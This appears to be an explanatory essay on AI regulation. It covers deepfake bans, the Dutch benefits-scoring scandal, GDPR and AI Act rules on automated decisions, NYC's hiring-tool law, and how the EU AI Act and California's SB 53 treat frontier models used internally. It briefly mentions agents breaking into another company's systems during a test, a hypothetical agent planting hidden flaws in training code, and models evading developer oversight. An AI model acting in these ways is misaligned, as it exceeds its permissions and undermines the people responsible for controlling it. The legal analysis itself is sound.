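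The European Union has added a ban aimed mostly at the tools. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited providers from supplying systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. These measures can include filters, training the model to refuse, and acting on reports of misuse. The provider's duty therefore applies before anyone has made or published an image.

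Deployers also break the ban if they use a system for this purpose. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so somebody who makes such an image at home probably falls outside this part of the ban. National criminal law may cover that person. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who create such images and then make them publicly accessible, but it doesn't require them to punish people who only create the images.

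### Should making the image be a crime?

The privacy objection is about how the police would enforce such an offence. Publication leaves evidence that the victim and others can find, while an image that never leaves a laptop is usually found only if someone searches the laptop. A broad duty on AI companies to look for offenders could also mean monitoring what all their users type. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on legal reform, recommended in 2022 that sharing fake intimate images should be a crime but that making them should not, partly because a ban on making them would be hard to enforce. Parliament later criminalised making them as well.

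The free-speech objection is that an image nobody else sees is close to a drawing or a fantasy. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that states could not punish people merely for possessing obscene material at home. Defenders of a US law against creating sexual deepfakes of adults would have to overcome that precedent or show that it doesn't apply.

There is a fairly good case for distinguishing *Stanley*, which concerned obscene films and didn't decide whether someone may turn an identifiable person's likeness into pornography without her consent. Supporters of creation offences argue that this violates her sexual autonomy even if nobody else sees the result. They also argue that she is at risk for as long as the file exists, since its maker can share it in seconds or lose control of it. Voyeurism law offers a partial parallel, because secretly filming someone undressed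 can be a crime even if the recording stays private. However, voyeurism involves recording a real private moment rather than inventing one.

Narrow drafting answers much of the free-speech objection. The European Union argues that its ban is proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows images made with consent and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers of general tools. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible depictions. The English offence is similarly limited to images that look like photographs or films, so political satirists can use a crude drawing without breaking either rule.

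A publication rule also puts lawful speech at risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US civil liberties group, objected to the TAKE IT DOWN Act because its 48-hour deadline gives platforms a reason to delete lawful material without checking the complaint. A creation offence doesn't give platforms that incentive.

The stronger objection is that the creation offence is hard to enforce, and how hard depends on how people make the images. A request to an online service can leave a record with the provider, and a request to another person leaves a message. Someone who runs a freely downloaded model on a home computer may leave no evidence anywhere else. The offence will probably be most useful when someone has already found an image, for example a partner who sees it on a shared computer, because the police can then act without proving that its maker showed it to anyone.

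## Hidden decisions about jobs and benefits

A label does little to help someone an organisation has scored in secret. In the best-known example, the Dutch tax authority scored claims for childcare benefit and wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on what they expect to earn and how much childcare they expect to use. Because these are estimates, honest mistakes are common, and the tax authority corrects the amount later. In 2013 the authority introduced a risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes as scoring applications "according to the risk of inaccuracy". An inaccuracy could be an honest mistake rather than fraud.

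The model learned from data which claims were most likely to be wrong. One input was a yes-or-no field for Dutch citizenship, according to Amnesty research reported by DutchNews.nl (2021). Poorer families also received high scores more often. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes under €20,000. The checks therefore fell mostly on people who could least afford a wrong decision. This doesn't prove the scores were wrong, since low earners get larger benefits and so may have more to repay after a mistake.

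The authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and being on it raised a parent's risk score, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. People on the list could not find out why they were there. The Dutch privacy regulator later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over the blacklist, which covered 270,000 people (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

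The model was only a first filter, after which officials examined the claims with the highest scores without learning why they were high. Officials could ask for documents, stop payments and demand money back. Another account in the AI Incident Database reports that over 20,000 parents were mislabelled as fraudsters, and the government's compensation scheme later recognised considerably more victims. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes how the affair pushed tens of thousands of families, often poor or from ethnic minorities, into poverty. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

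### How much of this was the model's fault?

Using nationality was a failure in the model's design, and the privacy regulator found the authority's treatment of dual nationality illegal and discriminatory. Giving officials a score without reasons was another design failure, because they could not judge whether the suspicion made sense.

The size of the repayments came from the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. The authority also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable payment plan.

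The model never assessed some of the victims. The authority's fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used them. Politico reports that in 2012, a year before the authority introduced the model, Chermaine Leysner received a demand to repay benefits going back to 2008.

I think a more accurate model would have helped fairly little, since it would have found more parents with small errors and the authority would have demanded everything back from them too. Under a fairer law, a biased model would still have sent officials to the wrong families, but most of those families would have faced an intrusive check rather than ruin. So oversight of the model alone could have caught the discrimination but could not have prevented the worst of the financial harm.

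### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a rule for decisions like these that is triggered by how the decision is made. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

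The weak point is the word "solely", because an organisation can put an employee at the end of the process and argue that a human made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision.

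The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. Otherwise, neither company might have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data.

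It is less clear that Article 22 would have stopped the Dutch model. The GDPR has applied only since May 2018, after much of the harm had occurred. The score also determined whose claim an official checked, and a court might not consider a check significant enough for Article 22 to apply. If officials routinely stopped payments because of a high score, the parents' case would be much stronger.

### High-risk uses under the AI Act

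Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that make a system "high-risk", including screening job applicants, deciding on promotions or dismissals, monitoring workers' performance, and determining whether people are eligible for essential public benefits or must pay them back. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers and authorities must notify the people concerned, and anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

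A system's classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not change that purpose, so a provider can't escape the rules simply by adding a person who approves each result. Article 22 differs on this point. A provider also can't escape the rules by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together.

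Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these helps if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, performance or economic situation. The Commission's draft examples show where it would draw the line.

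| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the "top 5 candidates" for a recruiter who can overrule it | Yes | The ranking is a main input to the decision |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters search | No | It has no material effect on who is selected |
| Suspends online tutors after three weeks of low scores | Yes | It can end their work on the platform |
| Polishes the wording of a manager's finished promotion report | No | The outcome stays the same |
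| Shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | No | It does not evaluate the claim |
| Looks for odd hiring decisions by evaluating recruiters' personal traits | Yes | It profiles the recruiters |

The Dutch model would probably be high-risk. It scored people's benefit claims using personal data, which looks like profiling, so calling it a "first filter" would not exempt it. But providers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies, and authorities may only discover a bad assessment after the system is in use. The guidelines are also non-binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt their final version by the end of 2026.

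These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the July amendment moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the rules start are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that introduces a scoring model in early 2027 could therefore have more than three years before these duties apply.

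### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, shows how companies can avoid a law that applies only when a tool has enough influence on a decision. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if an employer relies only on its score, ranking or other simplified output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

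Two employers can therefore use the same software on similar applicants while the law covers only one of them. It covers an employer that gives the software's score 51% of the weight, but not one that gives the score 40% and an interview 60%. Applicants can't see the weights, and the employer may not have written them down.

An employer that is covered must get an independent audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

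impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratio and doesn't prohibit tools that fall below 0.8.

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer and did not submit applications, so they could have missed notices that employers sent to applicants later.

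The study's title refers to the other employers' silence, which is ambiguous in the way that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns about. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but refrained from using them for jobs in New York City. That may count as a success for the law, but it could also mean that the company preferred not to publish its results.

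The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer may reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day, especially if the city is unlikely to impose it.

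### The state's audit and what followed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

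The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, which is a poor fit because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted most of the recommendations but declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints.

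Enforcement may become stricter anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will be more aggressive across its work under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither change gives outsiders a way to check an employer's claim that its tool doesn't count.

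### Workday and Colorado

*Mobley v. Workday* relies instead on ordinary discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its platform rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The case was still under way in October 2026, when Mills (2026) described it in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* as a test of whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims under state law. If Mobley wins, vendors will have a reason to test their tools even where no AI law requires it.

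In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI used in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems' impact. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and focuses on notices, explanations after unfavourable decisions, and chances to correct data or get a human review. It applies where automated technology "materially influences" a decision, so companies will again have to judge how much a tool mattered.

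### Cost and vagueness

Employers object that rules like these are expensive and hard to interpret. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce against a newer set of New York City AI bills. He says that their broad definitions could cover routine office software, that businesses can't estimate costs before the city has written the standards, and that overlapping penalties invite lawsuits. But he does not reject all use-based rules. He asks the city to concentrate on "clearly defined high-risk uses", which is roughly the approach of Annex III.

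The EU has answered part of the objection about breadth. Annex III is a closed list, Article 6(3) exempts minor tasks, and the European Commission cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act. The EU also postponed the duties, partly so that technical standards could be ready first, as Tomkowitz wants New York to do. The delay leaves job applicants and benefit claimants without the new protections for 16 more months.

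The fairly precise definition in Local Law 144 also has a drawback, because employers can work out from it exactly how little weight to give a score if they want to avoid an audit. A rule that covered any tool used to rank applicants would be simpler to apply and harder to avoid, but more employers would have to pay for audits. New York already reduces that expense by letting employers that use the same vendor's tool pool their data, provided each contributes its own.

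### A manager who asks a chatbot

Use-based rules work best on systems that an organisation buys or builds for a known purpose. A ranking tool or a benefits model has a vendor or a development team, a budget and usually some documentation that an inspector can ask for. The rules are much harder to apply to a manager who has to cut one job, pastes six colleagues' appraisals into a general chatbot and privately asks whom to dismiss.

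Dismissal is on the Annex III list, and the European Commission's draft includes decisions that a human formally takes while relying significantly on AI. Whether the chatbot is high-risk still depends on how its provider presents it. If the provider markets it for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude uses on the list, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. If the provider clearly excludes them, an employer that adopts the chatbot for dismissals anyway can take on the provider's duties. One manager using it against company policy probably wouldn't make the employer take on those duties.

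The larger problem is that nobody else knows the manager used a chatbot, so the employer can't notify workers and the dismissed colleague has no reason to ask for an explanation of the AI's role. Article 22 might apply if the manager just followed the chatbot's answer, but the manager can say it was only one opinion. Local Law 144 wouldn't apply, because it covers hiring and promotion but not dismissal.

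The colleague could still rely on ordinary employment law. In most European countries an employer must be able to justify a dismissal, and discrimination is illegal even if the idea came from a chatbot. The chat history could become evidence in court if somebody thinks to ask for it. An employer could make managers' use of chatbots for such decisions easier to detect by giving them an approved chatbot and keeping its logs. But the employer would then be monitoring what managers type, and a manager who wanted privacy could use their own phone.

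## The EU AI Act and models used only by their developer

An AI company can train a powerful model and give it only to its own engineers. The AI Act neither expressly covers nor expressly exempts this internal use. The argument that the Act applies is fairly good if the engineers work in the EU and weak if they work in California.

Most advanced models are used only by their developer for some time. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their best public ones in early 2026.

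### Systems, models and four legal terms

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as an interface or tools. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks competently. Article 3 defines four terms that determine who has duties and when.

| Term | Meaning | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name | Both |
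| Deployer | Uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes | Systems |
| Placing on the market | First supplying something for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free | Both |
| Putting into service | Supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use" in the EU | Systems |

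Because of the words "for own use", an organisation can't avoid the rules on high-risk systems by building one itself. A benefits office that develops its own scoring system becomes the system's provider once the office starts using it.

Article 2(1)(a) of the Act covers providers who put AI systems into service, but it mentions general-purpose models only where a provider places them on the market. One likely reason is that legislators thought of these models mainly as components that one company supplies to others. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. That duty has no purpose if no other company gets the model.

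The Act also builds on EU product law, where duties usually begin when a product enters the market. *The EU AI Act*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the rules on AI models as a late addition, made after critics complained that the draft didn't cover models like GPT.

### The 10^25 FLOP presumption

The component view fits the most capable models less well, because their extra duties have little to do with customers. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". A common estimate of training compute is:

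training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but the provider's duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

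Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties make sense for an unreleased model, which somebody can steal or misuse like any other. However, the European Commission says the notification duty applies to models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that never plans to sell a model could argue that it has nothing to notify.

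How the Act treats internal models also affects what it achieves for released ones. A company can train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Slaughter and May points out that the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. If the company sells only the student and keeps the teacher for internal use, the teacher may be the only model above the compute threshold.

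### Four ways to bring internal use within the Act

Pistillo first wrote his analysis as a memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and related dangers. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the memorandum, which Pistillo revised in 2026 as a chapter of a legal commentary. He considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but finds four readings of Article 2(1), all concerning AI systems, under which it would.

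**Putting a system into service.** On the most natural reading, which gives "own use" its ordinary meaning, a developer that gives its staff in the EU access to an internal system supplies that system for its own use. It is less clear whether an engineer in Dublin giving instructions to a system on servers in Iowa counts as use "in the Union".

**Placing a system on the market.** Pistillo argues that a "commercial activity" doesn't have to be a sale. The Commission's guide to EU product rules refers to supplying goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation includes use in a trader's own business. But on this reading, a company would place a product on the market by letting its own employees use it. Pistillo concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that and "putting into service".

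The Act covers deployers, meaning those who use an AI system, if they are established or located in the EU, wherever the system comes from. A US developer with engineers in Paris might therefore be covered. But the deployer would normally be the company rather than the engineers, so a court would have to decide whether a Paris office is enough. Even if it is, most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk uses.

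The Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a developer that runs an AI research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff. Slaughter and May explains that legislators wanted to stop companies from avoiding the Act by having EU data processed elsewhere, but that the wording could cover far more. The Commission has said that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in the EU shouldn't be enough by itself for the Act to apply. A company that deliberately sends results to its own staff there would find it hard to rely on that statement.

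None of these readings alone would impose many duties on a developer. Even if the Act covers an internal coding system, writing software isn't on its list of high-risk uses, and source code doesn't need a label. The duties that would make a real difference apply to providers of models with systemic risk, so supporters of coverage need to show that the Act also covers the model inside the system.

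### How Recital 97 connects the system to the model

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo uses this to argue in three steps:

1. A company that uses an advanced model internally almost always builds it into a system, because the model needs tools and access to data to be useful.
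2. The company puts that system into service when its staff start using it.
3. The model then counts as placed on the market, so the model duties apply.

The first step is the safest, since the European Commission also considers that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system. A company might still run a bare model in an experiment, but could do much less with it. The second step depends on a court accepting that an AI company's use of its own tools is "own use" like any other.

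The third step is the most vulnerable because it relies on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a rule but can't itself be one. A developer could argue that Article 2 covers only models placed on the market, and that legislators would have written "put into service" for models too if they had wanted to cover internal use. One could reply that the Act doesn't define "use on the Union market" very precisely, so the recital clarifies an unclear term rather than creating a new rule.

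Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover a company's in-house systems based on narrow, weaker models but not those based on its most capable ones. He considers this odd, but acknowledges that legislators may have wanted lighter rules for general-purpose models.

Under an exception in the recital, the model duties don't apply if a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. But the next sentence, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

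The European Commission has explained this exception in two ways. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) makes the exception unavailable for models with systemic risk. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give, as an example of market placement, a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The example doesn't mention systemic risk.

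So a company that uses a very capable model only for inessential internal work can find support for either answer. It could also argue that "always" applies only to models the Act already covers, and doesn't determine when a model is covered. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

### The exemptions for research and development

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built specifically for scientific research and development and used for that "sole purpose". AI companies call much of their internal work research, but Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow. On his reading, the developer must both build and use the model for science alone, which excludes a general-purpose model that the company also plans to sell. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately and doesn't give it this exemption.

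The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, which relaxes some rules for scientific research done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. REACH treats scaling up a production process as product-oriented research. By analogy, training a small deceptive model to study deception would be scientific, while finding a way to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

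The analogy to chemicals law has limits, some of which Pistillo raises himself. A very large project can still be scientific, as the Large Hadron Collider is. The GDPR, which is closer to AI than chemicals law is, takes a broad view of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a discovery about how networks learn may soon become the basis of a product.

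It is also unclear whether the model itself must be built for science or only the system that uses it. The exemption refers to "AI systems or AI models", so a company could build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and argue that the system qualifies. Pistillo leaves this question open.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo interprets this as covering work done on a model but not work the model does for its developer, so the exemption would end when internal use begins.

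But internal use may have no clear start date. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and that more and more staff began using them. Each snapshot was both an unfinished model under test and a tool that people used for their work, so a regulator would have trouble saying when development ended.

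Developers have a better objection based on Article 3(63), whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". They can argue that an unreleased model that helps to build its successor fits this description. If so, it isn't a general-purpose model under the Act, and Recital 97 doesn't apply to it.

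Pistillo answers that building the model into a working system already places it on the market, so the exclusion no longer applies. This is somewhat circular, since each side assumes its own view of when market placement happens. Recital 97 describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, but the article omits the word "sole". I think the exclusion is the strongest argument against coverage, because it is set out in an article, while the case for coverage relies on a recital.

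### Example: a lab in Munich

Suppose a lab in Munich has trained a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has no customers for it yet. Its engineers use the model as an agent that writes and runs training code for the next model, which the lab intends to sell.

| Provision | Likely result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a system into service | Met | Whether a developer's use of an unfinished tool counts |
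| Placing a system on the market | Probably not met | Nobody outside the lab receives anything |
| Deployer in the EU | Met | Brings few duties for coding |
| Output used in the EU | Not relevant | Covers only companies outside the EU |
| Recital 97 | The model probably counts as placed on the market | Article 3(63), and the limited force of recitals |
| Exception for internal processes | Probably unavailable | Whether "always" decides the question |
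| Article 2(6), scientific research | Doesn't apply | A system built only for research might qualify |
| Article 2(8), earlier development | Exempts work on the next model | Whether it also exempts the tool |

The lab's best argument under Article 2(8) would be that writing training code is a development activity for the next model. That model isn't on the market, so the activity would be exempt, including the agent that does it. But the agent is a separate model that the lab has already put to work. If the argument succeeded, the agent would be exempt when it built another AI model but might be covered when the same engineers used it for the lab's accounts, even though building AI models is the riskier use.

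If the exception for internal processes turned out to be available, the lab would have to show that the agent's work isn't essential to a product. That would be easy if the agent fixed a few errors a week, but hard if engineers had stopped writing training code themselves. Even then, the lab could argue that its *existing* products would run without the agent.

The Munich lab probably has to assess the model's systemic risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. A careful lawyer would advise the lab to do all three, but could also make a reasonable defence if it hadn't.

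### The same lab in California

If the company, its engineers and its servers were in California instead, the lab would not be putting a system into service for its own use in the EU, and it would not be a deployer located there. The Act would then apply only if someone used the system's output in the EU, which would not happen if that output were training code that never left California.

If the lab sent the code to a small team in Dublin that trains models there, Article 2(1)(c), the provision on outputs, might cover the agent as a system. The duties for models with systemic risk still wouldn't clearly apply, because the provision mentions only systems and the lab hasn't placed the model on the EU market in the usual sense.

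If the lab later sells the next model in Europe, the Act will cover that model. The Act gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. Code is content, but a model trained with the code is at least one step further away, which weakens the argument that the new model is an "output" of the agent that helped to build it.

Where the engineers work therefore matters a great deal, although the risk to Europeans may be the same either way. If the agent inserted a hidden flaw into the training code, customers in Munich would be just as exposed to it after the move. A developer outside the EU that wants to avoid the question also has a reason to keep its newest internal models from its European staff.

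### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in how EU and US rules treat internal use: unclear coverage, assessments that don't keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information. The Code does more to address the second gap than the other two.

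Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before they place it on the market. They also agree to evaluate the model again when certain changes occur in its training compute, its inference compute (the computing power it uses while it works) or its "affordances", such as its tools. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

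Under the Code, changes that can require a company to update its report on a model include access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute. This adds something like a process trigger to rules that otherwise depend on capability. The Munich lab might give its agent a password for the main training cluster, or let it work for ten hours on each task instead of ten minutes. Outsiders wouldn't notice either change, and neither alters the model, but either could make a mistake much more serious.

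Companies define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so a company could treat internal use as less risky because it trusts its employees. Companies also judge for themselves whether a change is "material". Kwon and Casper warn that a company could make many small changes and call each one immaterial, even if together they made the system far more capable.

Companies must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, even if nobody outside the company has used it. They must submit a full model report, with detailed evaluation results, only when they place the model on the market. Before that, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, a general description of its procedures. The full report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop other models. If the company releases the model after six months of internal use, the regulator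 may learn about that use six months late, and if the company never releases it, the regulator may never find out.

That is how Kwon and Casper interpret the Code, and it probably reflects what companies do. But this interpretation conflicts with the argument from Recital 97, which Kwon and Casper also accept for most internal models. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, a company should have to provide the full report when its engineers start using the system. Supporters of broad coverage can't easily apply the recital to the risk assessment but not to the report.

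The Code also can't settle whether the Act covers a particular internal model, since it applies only to models that the Act already covers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The model duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May reviewed the rules after fines became available and found that many of the issues that matter most to providers were still unclear.

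OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, a few weeks before that power began. It is unclear whether Article 2(8) exempts such a test. According to the text on Hannes Snellman's site, the exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A developer could say that this refers to tests deliberately run outside the laboratory, and that a test meant to be isolated stays exempt even if the isolation fails. A regulator could answer that the agents acted on another company's real computers, whatever the developer had planned. If the Act covers the model, the developer has to report a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code in either case.

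The Commission could remove much of the uncertainty about its own position by adding to its guidelines an example of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP that only its developer's staff use, and only to build other models. Developers would then know whether to expect enforcement, although they could still challenge the Commission's view in court.

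## California's rules for internal use of frontier models

If the Munich lab moved to California, SB 53 would not cover its model either, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and the lab used less than a third of that. For larger models, SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act because it mentions internal use in several of its duties. However, most of what a company must report about that use goes only to the state.

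### Thresholds and duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later training by its developer. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune is therefore over the threshold. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large" frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

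Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the third party gets it mainly to help develop or evaluate it. Without that exception, a developer would have to publish its release report before outside testers could begin the work the report is supposed to describe.

| Duty of a large frontier developer | What sets it off | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Being a large frontier developer | The public |
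| Publish a transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summarise risk assessments of internal use | The calendar, every three months by default | The state only |
| Report a critical safety incident | The incident | The state only |

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report only has to include basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer's report must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments.

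The framework is a public document in which the company must describe how it reviews risks before deploying a model or using it "extensively" inside the company, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) links to growing concern about AI systems evading controls. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

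These duties cover only "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Many harms from internal use fall outside this definition. For example, Kwon and Casper mention that companies may use their best models to analyse users' private behaviour and keep them engaged for longer, which a company could do to millions of people without including it in any report under SB 53.

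### One model from January to September

Suppose a large developer finishes training a frontier model in January, and its staff start using the model in February. In April they let it start training runs and change code on the company's main computing cluster, and in September the company releases it. The company sends its summaries to the state at the end of each quarter.

| Date | Event | What the public learns about the model | What the state learns about it |
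|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training ends | Nothing | Nothing |
| February | Staff start using it | Nothing | Nothing |
| End of March | First summary | Nothing | The company's account of any risk assessment of internal use |
| April | It gets new tools | Nothing | Nothing |
| End of June | Second summary | Nothing | The risks of the new tools, if the company assessed them |
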